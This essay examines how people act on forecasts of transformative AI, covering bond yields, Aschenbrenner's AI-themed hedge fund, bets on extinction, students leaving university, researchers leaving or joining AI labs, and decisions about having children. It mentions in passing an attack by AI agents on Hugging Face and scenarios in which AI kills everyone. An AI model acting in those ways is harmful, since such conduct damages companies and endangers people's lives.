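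Real interest rates have risen a lot since 2021. The 30-year rate was −0.6% at the end of that year, according to Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*. By November 23, 2026, it was 3.19% and the 10-year rate was 2.78%, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). The 10-year rate was about one percentage point higher than a year before. Four days earlier, the US government sold 10-year inflation-protected bonds at 2.903%, the highest rate at such a sale since July 2002, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

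The rise in the rate on these bonds since 2021 has many possible explanations besides investors coming to expect transformative AI soon. The central bank bought a large part of these bonds during the pandemic, which pushed the 2021 rate unusually low. In November, investors thought the bank was about 95% likely to raise its own rate in December. Mint's *Inflation protection is on sale* mentions the supply of government bonds and AI companies' enormous demand for loans, which would raise rates even if investors expected only modest improvements from AI.

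In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tried to separate the causes of the rise in the long-run real interest rate, which was about one percentage point since 2020. They estimated the rate daily and added up its movements in the three days around each piece of news. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, while the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases. They call the rise a puzzle. Investors may absorb news about AI gradually, which a three-day window would miss.

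In Maresca's 2025 model, with no race for wealth and no risk of extinction, the 30-year interest rate would be 5.7% using Metaculus's forecast dates for transformative AI and 7.2% using Cotra's. Without any prospect of transformative AI, it would be 2.8%. The actual rate, 3.19%, is much closer to the last figure. This rough comparison suggests that the investors who hold most of the money in the bond market are probably not betting on explosive growth, though bond traders have no special knowledge of AI and could be wrong.

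A saver can use these rates without deciding who is right. At 3.19% above inflation, $10,000 grows to about $25,700 in today's money over 30 years, so people who prepare for a slow future are better rewarded. Long bonds are a poor choice for someone who expects long-term rates to rise. If the 30-year rate rose to 5.7%, a bond that pays everything at the end of 30 years would lose about half its value. Richter gives the example of an ordinary 30-year government bond from August 2020 that was selling at about 48 cents on the dollar in July 2026.

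### From a scenario essay to a hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner has invested boldly based on an AI scenario. He worked for the FTX Future Fund, an effective altruist grant-maker funded largely by the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, until Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November 2022. He then joined OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence. Protos' *Former FTX member Leopold Aschenbrenner's $20B AI fund blows up* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over a disputed leak.

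That June he published "Situational Awareness", a long essay that extrapolated from the growth in computing power and the improvement in algorithms between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He concluded that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that automated researchers could then produce superintelligence within a few years. He expected companies to spend vast sums on chips, data centres and power stations along the way. An investor who believed this could buy shares in the firms that supply them.

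Aschenbrenner started a fund with the same name later that year. According to Protos' *Leopold Aschenbrenner is back to losing money in AI stocks* (2026), it had about $225 million, some of it from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. He said he had put almost all his own wealth into it. The fund gained 439% after fees in the first half of 2026 and held about $45 billion at its peak.

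The fund nearly collapsed in July. For every $100 of its investors' money, it held $160 of shares it expected to rise and had bet $100 against shares it expected to fall. With that much borrowing, a 40% fall in the first group and a 10% rise in the second would lose $74 of every $100 invested. Mint's *From Nvidia to gold* reports that the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Kioxia, which the fund owned, fell by 55% to 65%, while some of the software companies it had bet against rose by as much as 50%. The fund lost 67% from its June high and sold about $16 billion of shares in one trade, reportedly to the rival investment firm Citadel.

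The fund lost 65% over the whole third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026). An investor who put in $100 in January had $539 by the end of June and about $189 three months later. Someone who invested on July 1 had $35 left of every $100 and would need a 186% gain to break even.

Aschenbrenner began buying again in September, this time mostly through options, which limit the loss to the price paid for them. AI shares then fell sharply. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) cites an analysis of the fund's public holdings at the end of September, all of which had fallen by mid-November. The largest stake it lists, more than $440 million in the Australian data-centre company SharonAI, lost 58% in October and another 11% in November. The filing doesn't show whether the fund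 still owned these shares, so its autumn losses aren't known. The fund also had a large private stake in Anthropic, which went public in November at $83 a share, fell below $74 within a week and closed at $91.88 on November 27.

In a 167-page letter to investors that month, Aschenbrenner accepted responsibility for July and wrote that the fund should never have been at risk. He didn't give up the scenario, and expects Claude to do 95% of Anthropic's research by November 2027 and Anthropic and OpenAI together to be earning more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Analysts expect $130 billion from Anthropic for all of 2027. Sen quotes him in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* as saying that many of the fund's predictions had come true, "and yet we also learned how wrong we could be".

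AI progress in 2026 was closer to what his essay predicted than to what most economists expected, and the AI Futures Project's November forecasts also pointed to 2027. But an investor can't learn from a scenario about technology which companies will profit, what their shares already cost, or how far those shares will drop along the way. He also lost money on some of the news that supported his view. In September, an alarming essay by Anthropic's chief executive about how soon AI could become dangerous set off a fall in AI shares, partly because investors feared that development would slow down.

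A household that owns AI shares as a hedge against losing work to AI faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The shares may well rise if AI replaces office workers, but in October a programmer could have seen her job prospects worsen while her shares fell. The hedge is more useful to someone who has no debt and can wait. It is least useful to employees of AI companies, because their pay and savings would fall together.

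### Why a bet on doom is hard to collect

Sceptics often tell people who expect a catastrophe to put money on it, and the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that they bet against the stock market. But if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to pay out or spend the winnings. Even a lesser disaster could close the banks and courts that would settle the bet.

Betting on an AI-caused collapse also requires getting the timing right. Suppose an investor expects a collapse between 2028 and 2030 and bets against shares. If AI makes companies hugely profitable in those years and the collapse comes in 2032, she loses everything and spends her last few years poor, even though she was right about the danger.

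A pessimist can bet on extinction by taking the money in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which Yudkowsky repays only if the world survives. If he values money equally in both years, he should expect to gain from the bet if he thinks extinction by 2030 is more than 50% likely.

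Such a bet works for $100 between people who trust each other. For $1 million, Caplan would want to know that Yudkowsky could still pay in 2030, and might ask him to set aside money or a house as security. But the pessimist gains only by spending money before the end he expects, so the more he sets aside to protect the sceptic, the less he gains from the bet.

Interest rates are weaker evidence about extinction than about explosive growth. Investors who expect explosive growth can bet on higher rates and spend the winnings, but those who expect extinction profit only if enough other people become frightened, and rates rise, while there is still time to spend the money. If they expect the world to stay calm until the last month, they have little reason to trade on their beliefs, which will then barely affect rates.

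People who want to bet on their beliefs about AI can choose an event that would come before any catastrophe, such as AI doing most of a company's research by the end of 2027, so that the loser can still pay. The result would show whether the pessimist understands how fast AI is moving, but not whether AI will kill anyone.

Critics also look for evidence in how pessimists save. The psychologist Paul Bloom met a computer scientist who gave humanity a 99% chance of extinction within about ten years. Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education. The man avoided the question, and Bloom suspected that his beliefs had no effect on how he lived. In the two-period model, someone with a 1% chance of needing their savings should cut their saving rate from 50% to 9%, or to nothing if they can count on even a modest pension. If the computer scientist was saving as much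 as his colleagues, Bloom had reason to doubt that he believed his 99% estimate. Bloom would have had much less reason to doubt someone who said 50%, because that person should still save 41% under the same assumptions.

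## Leaving university and changing careers

Most students aren't paying into a pension, so acting on an AI scenario mainly means changing how they spend their time. Joshua Clymer was studying mathematics and computer science at Columbia University when he took a gap year in the autumn of 2022, and by the following May he didn't expect to go back. He told Marketplace there was a very high chance that AI would replace most jobs within two decades, so he saw little point in spending two more years on a diploma. He also feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and he wanted to help prevent that before AI took over that work as well.

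Clymer spent part of the year at the Center for AI Safety, where his officemate had left a computer science degree at Stanford because AI was developing so fast. Leaving Columbia led Clymer to the career he wanted. He went on to investigate how AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, according to METR's *Josh Clymer*. *Joshua Clymer*, a profile from the safety research training programme MATS, lists his employer as Redwood Research, where he works on structured arguments that an AI system is safe.

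Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes in 2025. She had hoped to meet people at MIT who wanted to make AI safe, but was apparently disappointed, according to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and had no plans to return to MIT.

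All three of these students ended up at the same organisation, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens to people who leave. A student who dropped out and found no work would be much less likely to appear in an article about AI.

### Why students leave

Blair feared extinction, Clymer feared that his skills would become obsolete, and both wanted to start work on AI safety early. These reasons can support different decisions.

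Extinction would make a degree worthless, but also any other long-term plan. A student who expects to die in 2030 has no reason to leave university if she enjoys it, and if she is bored there, she has a reason to leave whether or not she finds a job. Blair's fear would come true only if the catastrophe came sooner than it does in *AI 2027*. A four-year degree begun in 2023 ends in 2027, about three years before the AI in the "race" ending kills everyone in mid-2030. Blair's decision makes more sense as an attempt to reduce the danger than as a way to enjoy the time she had left.

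People who fear that AI will make their skills obsolete have a reason to learn something else, or to earn money while they still can. In *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, a 19-year-old mathematics student in the European Union decided after reading the scenario *AI 2027* that a career in finance or data analysis was a dead end. The student expected AGI to do such work better and more cheaply by graduation in mid or late 2027, and planned to qualify for a manual job instead. The student treated the year in the scenario's title as a firm date, although most of its authors expected the events to come later.

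Benjamin Todd has argued that a student who could become a consultant shouldn't train as a plumber, but in his interview with Qureshi (2026) he made an exception for people already torn between college and a trade. For them, the case for developing complex physical skills is stronger than it used to be, though he expects robots to learn those skills eventually. The mathematics student had been planning an office career until recently, so the exception probably doesn't apply to them.

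The wish to start work early depends most directly on AI timelines. Nikola Jurkovic, who made some of the estimates behind *AI 2027*, told Forbes that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at college shortens that career by a year. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. By his figures, two more years at university would take up at least a third of the remaining working time. But leaving only helps if the student has something useful to do with those years and finishing the degree wouldn't make her much better at it.

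Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI was extremely unlikely within five years because AI still made up facts and reasoned badly. The mathematical results of 2026 have weakened the objection about reasoning a good deal, but his prediction runs to 2030 and could still be right.

### How much certainty it takes to abandon a degree

A rough calculation shows how confident a student would have to be. Suppose each further year at university costs her $60,000 ($20,000 in fees and $40,000 in lost pay), and the degree adds $20,000 a year to her pay for 40 years after graduation. These figures are invented, and real ones vary widely by subject and country. If she has two years left and discounts future pay at 5% a year, the extra pay is worth about $310,000 today.

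Let *p* be the chance that the degree has lost all its value by the time she graduates, because machines do graduates' work, everyone is rich or everyone is dead. Her expected gain from finishing, in thousands of dollars, is

310(1 − *p*) − 120.

This is positive if *p* is below 61%. The threshold changes a lot with the time she still has to spend:

| Years left | Cost of finishing | Value today if the degree keeps its worth | Finish if *p* is below |
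|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | $330,000 | 82% |
| 2 | $120,000 | $310,000 | 61% |
| 4 | $240,000 | $280,000 | 14% |

Two students with the same beliefs about AI can therefore have good reason to choose differently if one is about to start university and the other is about to graduate. The new student's position is better than it appears in the table, because she can enrol and reconsider after a year.

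With two years left, just over eight years of extra pay after graduation would cover the cost, so the degree doesn't have to keep its value for 40 years. That makes Clymer's worry about jobs a weak reason to leave, and his wish to work on AI safety a better one. He would have graduated in about 2025, so if AI replaced most jobs in 2043, he would have had 18 years of extra pay, worth about $210,000 when he was deciding.

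A student with two years left in late 2026 faces a harder decision. The AI Futures Project's November forecast gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If employers stopped paying for degrees as soon as such an AI existed, *p* could be on either side of the threshold. Employers would probably take longer, which favours finishing. A student who instead accepts the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median date of 2050 for AGI should clearly finish.

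AI could also make degrees more valuable for a while. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone worried about computer science asked *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*. One reply strongly discouraged almost anyone who wants an influential career from dropping out without an excellent alternative. Employers often set applicants a sample task, and if AI helps everyone do it well, employers may rely more on degrees to tell people apart. If that raised graduates' extra pay by half, the threshold for a student with two years left would rise from 61% to 74%.

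In *Question about my academic situation*, a 21-year-old Swede who had spent many hours with 80,000 Hours' career guide described starting a degree as a bet that AGI wouldn't come soon. Swedish citizens pay no tuition fees, so the cost would be three years of lost pay at $40,000 a year, or $120,000, and the threshold would be about 60%. The Swede put the chance of AGI coming soon at around 30% to 80%. Because that range includes the threshold, the calculation can't settle the question, and the student would do better to ask what they would do instead of studying.

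In *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, another forum user gave the mathematics student advice similar to Jeff Kaufman's. The user said that skipping university won't gain the student much if civilisation collapses in two or three years. They suggested basing the decision on the plausible futures where a degree matters more, and looking for a more effective response to the others. That is sensible for a student whose alternative is two quiet years at home, but less so for one who would be turning down a well-paid job.

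### Keeping a place open

A student who takes a leave of absence can try something else without giving up the degree. Suppose the university will hold her place for a year, and she spends it in the job she would have taken if she had quit. The delay lowers the value of the degree by $15,000. The table shows her expected gain, in thousands of dollars, with two years of study left. The last two columns assume, respectively, that she learns nothing during the year about whether the degree will keep its value, and that she finds out for certain.

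| *p* | Finish now | Quit for good | Leave, learn nothing | Leave, learn the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 128 | 0 | 116 | 140 |
| 50% | 35 | 0 | 28 | 88 |
| 80% | −58 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

Quitting is never better than taking leave, because keeping her place costs a student nothing and she may want to return. This is true even if she is 80% sure that her degree will be worthless. Compared with finishing straight away, taking leave costs her at most $12,000 in these examples and could gain her much more than that.

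A student who took a year's leave would learn something about when transformative AI might arrive, but not enough to be sure whether to return. If she had left in January 2026, she would have seen Eli Lifland's forecasts move several years closer by November, which would have given her a stronger reason to stay away.

Clymer took a gap year before deciding whether to leave university, which was less risky than dropping out straight away. Taking leave is harder for students who would lose a scholarship and for foreign students, who may need to stay enrolled to keep their visas.

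In *College life with short AGI timelines*, Jurkovic writes that his median estimate of the time until AGI was 20 years when he started at Harvard. It fell to three in his final year, and he later raised it to five. He thinks he would probably have dropped out by his third year if he hadn't been an international student who needed a degree to stay in the United States.

Instead he spent less time on his degree by designing his own major, which he estimates freed hundreds of hours for AI safety, and by avoiding nearly all time-consuming courses. He thinks he went slightly too far, because his work now requires more advanced statistics than he learned. A student who expected a 40-year career would have even more reason to regret missing those courses.

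When friends asked Jurkovic whether they should drop out, he asked, "Drop out to do what?" He encouraged those who had a full-time job in AI safety to leave. He hesitated if they planned to study alone and look for work, since they could do that while enrolled, without a gap in their CVs. He called university "a great waiting room". Boston had an unusually large group of students considering work on AI safety, but most of them stayed enrolled. By his count, there were more than 100 such students, while about ten students had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI over three years.

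A student at Georgia Tech was considering a similar compromise after one year of a computer science degree. In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, the student estimated their engagement with classes at about 65% in the first semester and 40% in the second, and expected around 15% in the next. Staying would therefore have meant studying very little, which made the degree look less valuable. Against leaving, the student worried about being too immature to contribute to a hard field, and admitted that their belief in short timelines was "pretty unprincipled". One commenter suggested an easier major that would take about 15 hours a week, and called a respectable degree good insurance in case AI takes longer.

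Some students make these decisions in distress. A commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* described crying at night over the destruction they thought was coming, then deciding to leave Stanford with "something that looks like a plan". A few days later, the post reminded the student of everything that bothered them about effective altruism. A student in that state has good reason to ask for a leave of absence before withdrawing, since their feelings about AI and the movement may change within the year.

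### Leaving AI companies, and joining them

Workers have made larger sacrifices than students. Nate Soares left the technology industry in 2014 for a job that paid a third of his previous salary. If the gap had stayed the same, he would have given up eight years of his old pay by 2026. Soares and Yudkowsky explain that he moved because the problem seemed important and few other people were working on it. Those reasons would have held even if he had expected superintelligence in 2060, so the career change, unlike his choice not to pay into a retirement account, doesn't become a mistake if AI develops slowly.

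Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, a year before he published *AI 2027*. He was prepared to lose his shares in the company rather than promise not to criticise it, though OpenAI later dropped that condition. He had called the race to AGI reckless. He told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. He said the departures weren't coordinated and that he thought people were "sort of individually giving up".

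Kokotajlo's scenario, *AI 2027*, gives a safety researcher some reason to stay. Its outcome depends on a decision inside the leading company, and if many of the worried employees have left by then, fewer people will be there to argue for caution. But a former employee can speak freely, and Kokotajlo reached far more people with the scenario than he could have with an internal memo. Short timelines make both kinds of influence more urgent but don't show which is greater.

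Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were locked in a race because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

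Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and its employees have to stay for six before they own any of their shares. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still had a financial interest in AI through his OpenAI shares, but he had criticised OpenAI in the same post. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to later.

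Two current employees publicly supported parts of Coxon's account. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger therefore shared much of Coxon's fear, but he stayed to work on the problem. If the chance of extinction depends on whether someone finds a way to control superintelligence, a person who can help find it may do more good inside the company. Coxon wanted other researchers to demand different conditions, which is easier to do from outside.

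*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down. According to the newsletter Telling the Future, Amodei cited the speed of AI progress and a recent attack by AI agents on the software company Hugging Face. The timing suggests that Coxon may have influenced him, but these reasons existed before Coxon resigned, so it is hard to know how much difference the resignation made.

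*Telling the Future* supported a slowdown but didn't accept that there was a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. It expressed more concern about swarms of AI agents damaging banks or the internet in the next few years. Cal Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* denied that Anthropic or OpenAI could build superintelligence. An engineer who agreed with Newport could still resign over the harm the companies might do while trying to build it, but wouldn't need to do so before 2030.

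The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman went in the opposite direction. At a press conference on July 23, 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He told Understanding AI (*Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*) that AI would very soon be far better than people at professional mathematicians' work, and that he wanted to use the publicity to draw people into AI safety. Within two months, Coxon was publicly criticising the company Tsimerman had joined, although both men thought AI was dangerous and improving quickly. A worried researcher choosing between their paths needs to judge whether AI companies listen to their own safety staff, as well as how quickly AI will improve.

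### How 80,000 Hours narrowed its advice

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it would now spend much less effort on everything else. It changed course because it thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also saw a limited period in which people could influence AGI, before laws and norms were settled.

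80,000 Hours kept its old articles online but expected to publish almost nothing new on subjects unrelated to AGI. Its job board would still list other jobs, but with a higher bar for including them. The head of its advising team wrote in *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising* that advisers would still talk to people interested in problems such as animal welfare, but would be more selective about applicants whose main interest wasn't AI. In its announcement, 80,000 Hours called the change "taking a bet" and acknowledged that it might not work out. It also said that some people who want to do as much good as possible should still work on other things.

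A commenter called Rocky, replying to the forum copy of 80,000 Hours' announcement, regretted the loss of an adviser that had built trust across many causes over 13 years and that newer organisations couldn't quickly replace. Rocky wanted a separate organisation for AGI under another name, and argued that even if transformative AI was five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now.

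80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website and might still create one. It was first deciding how to use its existing staff and website, which didn't reflect how urgent it thought AI was. It agreed that work on nuclear weapons and pandemics mattered, and would still cover such work where it helped the world cope with advanced AI. This answers Rocky's concern about pandemics better than the concern about causes with little connection to AI. A student who wants to work on global health now gets less help from the movement's best-known career adviser.

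Other members of the movement objected to how 80,000 Hours had made the decision. In *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a newcomer thought the change might be justified but was wary because the organisation had not been open enough or willing enough to take advice. Another critic accused it of treating the question of how to do the most good as settled. Koehler replied for 80,000 Hours that organisations have always had to choose a more immediate goal as a step towards doing good.

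A commenter named untanglerfish proposed that 80,000 Hours promise in advance to return to its broader work if short timelines proved wrong. For example, it might do so if investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if models failed a stated test by 2030. The announcement had said only that 80,000 Hours would look for signs that the plan was going wrong, and would need fairly strong reasons to change direction. A public commitment would be useful because an organisation that hires people for AI work, and attracts readers who want it, will find it harder each year to admit that AI progress is slow. Events since then have favoured the bet on short timelines, as investment has grown and AGI by 2030 looks more plausible than it did in early 2025.

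The figures in 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025 give only a rough idea of how many people changed their plans. The organisation knew of 142 people who found an opportunity through its job board in 2024, and 40 more in 2025 by the time of the review. These opportunities include volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs, in every cause the board covers. The organisation thinks the true number could be up to three times as high, or about 430 for 2024. Its advisers also hold around 1,400 calls a year, but a call doesn't necessarily change a person's plans.

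The headhunting service at 80,000 Hours offers better evidence of changed careers, though for fewer people. Staff restarted it in 2023, partly because they had come to expect transformative AI sooner, which made programmes that work quickly more attractive. By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours had counted 15 cases that year in which an organisation hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied by another route. Its video about *AI 2027* had 5.1 million views, but it came out only in July 2025, so the job figures can't show how many viewers later changed careers.

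### Mathematicians who had seen the results

In the autumn of 2026, many young mathematicians had doubts about their careers because of what AI had done. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. AI systems solved several other well-known problems over the summer, and in September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move.

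Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT surveyed graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). They began with graduate students at MIT, then invited anyone at that stage in mathematics or a neighbouring field. By early October they had answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*, about 70% thought they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics since mid-July, and 9% thought they had become more likely.

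Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, a Hindi news report on the survey, gives more of the answers:

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| AI will make it harder to get a permanent university post | 76.3% |
| AI has reduced my desire to struggle with hard problems | 76.5% |
| Research funding will move from universities to AI companies | 69% |
| I worry whether mathematics will still be a meaningful career for me in ten years | 59% |

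Some mathematicians had lost some of their desire to struggle with problems, and about as many said they wouldn't be happy if AI solved a problem they had worked on for months or years. Some had become reluctant to share unfinished research. For these mathematicians, AI threatened both the part of the job they enjoyed and their chance of getting a job, and saving more money would help only with the risk of not getting a job.

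The 70% would include someone whose estimate of staying fell from 95% to 90% as well as someone who had already applied for another job, so the survey doesn't show that 70% will leave. The respondents chose to take part, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and her colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and note that opinions in the field are changing quickly.

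Mathematicians who spoke to Understanding AI at a conference in July were often more hopeful. The reporter interviewed more than 20, from new graduate students to prominent professors, and many thought AI would help their research in the near term. They also said that solving open problems is only one of the purposes of mathematics. Those interviews took place before the Navier–Stokes result. Waiting to see what happens is also less risky for a professor with a permanent post than for a student who still needs one.

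These mathematicians have better evidence that AI can do part of their work than people who have only read a scenario, but they still have to predict how universities will respond. Departments may hire fewer people, or they may pay mathematicians to choose problems, explain AI's proofs and teach. A doctoral student with a year left can finish while she finds out, at fairly little risk. A student about to begin a five-year doctorate takes a bigger risk by assuming that academic jobs will be there at the end.

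The 19-year-old who read *AI 2027* was right about how soon AI would do difficult mathematics. Their conclusion about a manual job was much less well supported, because the degree was also meant to lead to finance or data analysis, where employers still hire people.

In a 2025 survey of more than 4,000 British students and graduates, 11% of the graduates had changed their career plans because of AI, mostly because they feared their intended jobs would become obsolete, according to FE News' *1 in 10 Graduates Changing Careers due to the Threat of AI*. The article quotes Moli Hitchen, who had studied Korean and Japanese to become a translator but saw demand for human translators falling. Hitchen was finishing a master's degree and looking for a job in consultancy or marketing that would still use the languages.

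## Deciding whether to have children

People who leave a career can often return to it, but having a child is irreversible, and past a certain age the decision not to have one usually is too. Even so, some members of the effective altruism and LessWrong communities have decided against having children because of their AI timelines, while others with similar timelines have had children anyway.

Around 2022, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that they had indefinitely postponed having a second child after coming to expect transformative AI much sooner in 2020. The member and their wife badly wanted the child and could have had one by then. The member was also spending two-thirds of their time in San Francisco for work, while their wife and first child lived in Boston. If the member had still expected transformative AI to be 30 years away, as they did in 2019, they would probably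 have tried to settle in Boston, even if their work suffered somewhat.

Daniel Kokotajlo gave a similar account on LessWrong. He wrote that he did not have a second child because his timelines had gone from a 30% chance by 2040 to more than 70%, and that they had shortened further since. The two comments are so alike that they may describe the same family, so it is safer not to count them as two cases.

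Kokotajlo's decision doesn't seem to have lasted. In May 2025 he said that his wife, his friends and "my kids", in the plural, helped him get by (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). At the time he guessed that the events of *AI 2027* would come in about 2028, so if he had changed his mind, it was probably not because the danger seemed further off. In a later interview, reported in Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, he said he and his wife had discussed not having another child because the future was so uncertain.

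Other LessWrong members have ruled children out or come close to it. One would have loved to have healthy children who outlived them, but didn't expect that to happen and didn't want their children to die early. Their career played no part in the decision. Another, aged 34, wrote that he and his partner wouldn't be ready for three years and that she was older than he was, which made biological children unlikely. They were still considering adoption.

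By contrast, a MIRI employee who considered themselves among the most pessimistic forecasters anywhere announced that they were having a child that year. A member of the rationalist community since 2011, also with short timelines, had two young children, did not regret it and probably planned to have a third. The Indian doctor who expected to be dead by his forties also meant to have children, even if they died in childhood. These people were often as frightened as those who decided against children, so something other than the forecast must explain their different choices.

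### Harm to the child

One LessWrong member had always wanted children, but found the idea distressing as the time to have them approached and AI timelines shortened. The member asked whether the children would suffer if AI killed everyone, and whether the parents would be at fault for having them while knowing the danger.

Two people who replied expected that an AI that killed everyone would do it quickly. One of them listed the conditions that would have to hold for the fear to come true. AGI would have to arrive during the child's life, be unsafe and unfriendly, make the world much worse, kill everyone, do so violently, and torture people first. Only the last two conditions would make the child's death cruel, and the commenter saw no reason why an AI would do either. This argument is more reassuring about suffering than about early death. Kokotajlo already accepts most of the earlier conditions.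 He told Bartlett (2026), in *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks*, that there was a 70% chance of AI going horribly wrong.

Another reply was that for much of history parents had children knowing that about half would die before they grew up. Someone objected that those deaths were separate events, whereas AI would kill all of a family's children or none of them. For a couple with three children, each with a 50% chance of reaching adulthood, the chance of losing all three is 12.5% if the risks are independent and 50% if a single event kills all or none. But each child's prospects are the same in both cases, so the objection is about the parents' loss. In an extinction, the parents would die as well.

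The worry is harder to answer if AI could lead to something worse than death. Some LessWrong members fear futures with suffering on an enormous scale, though others thought it very unlikely that anyone alive today would experience it. One member was very averse to creating a child who might, but admitted that the child might instead live for billions of years in a utopia. Someone who lets a tiny chance of torture decide the question therefore has to explain why an equally tiny chance of an extremely long, happy life shouldn't count as much. Many people think that extreme suffering matters more than extreme happiness, and for them the risk of such suffering may be the strongest reason not to have a child.

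### Whether a short life is worth starting

Julia Wise, a mother of three in Boston, described a new kind of parenting anxiety in her essay *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), according to *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* (Wallace, 2025). In the essay, she recalls that a friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether they should have a child when there might be a nuclear war. The priest said yes. Wise thinks it is better for a child who will be reasonably happy to have her life cut short than never to be born. Most children seem to her to have a pretty good time from about age one, so even 5 or 10 years would be well worth having.

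Wise acknowledges that her reasoning assumes the worst outcome is death, and she advises anyone who is undecided to think harder than she has about the possibility of a dystopia. Her older children said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer, but this is weak evidence because few children would tell their mother otherwise.

The distressed LessWrong member had a different objection, that a child's happiness depends on hope for the future and would be false without it. Several people disagreed because they remembered reading, playing and doing things for fun as children, and hardly thinking about adulthood. If anything, adults are more likely than children to need a purpose to enjoy what they are doing.

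A more serious objection is that a child who dies at six loses decades of life, while a child who is never conceived loses nothing. Many philosophers accept roughly this kind of asymmetry, holding that there is reason not to create a miserable life but no reason to create a happy one. This gives the objection only limited support, because six happy years followed by a quick death from AI are not a miserable life. On this view, the parents have no duty to have the child and no strong reason to refrain.

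Antinatalists think it is wrong to create new lives at all. One commenter on *Would you have a baby in 2024*, a LessWrong discussion, had argued since 2012 that people should hold off until humanity better understands what it can hope for from existence. The commenter now expects superintelligence within five years and thinks there isn't much longer to wait. But if the commenter would have given the same advice without expecting AI, the advice isn't really based on an AI scenario.

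One person who replied, the parent of a toddler, compared the fear of AI to the fear of climate change, which also leads some people to decide against having children. The parent suspected that people make both decisions because the world feels out of control, and warned that members of an online community can frighten one another without learning anything new. But the comparison fails in one respect, because people worried about climate change are usually told that it won't make life much worse or shorter for children in rich countries, and nobody who takes extinction from AI seriously can say that about AI.

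### Time taken from work on AI risk

LessWrong members were discussing whether to have children long before they worried much about when transformative AI would arrive. *Should you have children*, which summarises 26 posts on family planning, begins with a 2010 thread about parents' happiness and the loss of free time. People who work on AI safety later had another use for that time, which was reducing the risk from AI. Kokotajlo said that a big part of the question was whether a person was helping to reduce that risk and whether a child would get in the way. He said that both were true for him.

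The strongest form of the argument against having a child now also appeals to children's interests. If a researcher could slightly lower the chance of extinction, her work would protect every child alive, including any she already had. Two years of broken sleep could impair that work when it matters most, so having a baby then might be the wrong choice even for someone who loves children.

The strength of the case for delaying a child depends on how soon people expect the decisive moment. The MIRI employee who was about to become a parent thought that a large chance of disaster within two years was a solid reason not to spend those years pregnant or with an infant. When Kokotajlo put a second child on hold, his 70% estimate covered the period up to 2040. A child born in 2021 would be about five now, and the most tiring years would have ended before the forecasts became most alarming. By the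 MIRI employee's test, the argument for waiting was fairly weak for Kokotajlo in 2020 and is much stronger in December 2026, when he expects superintelligence next year.

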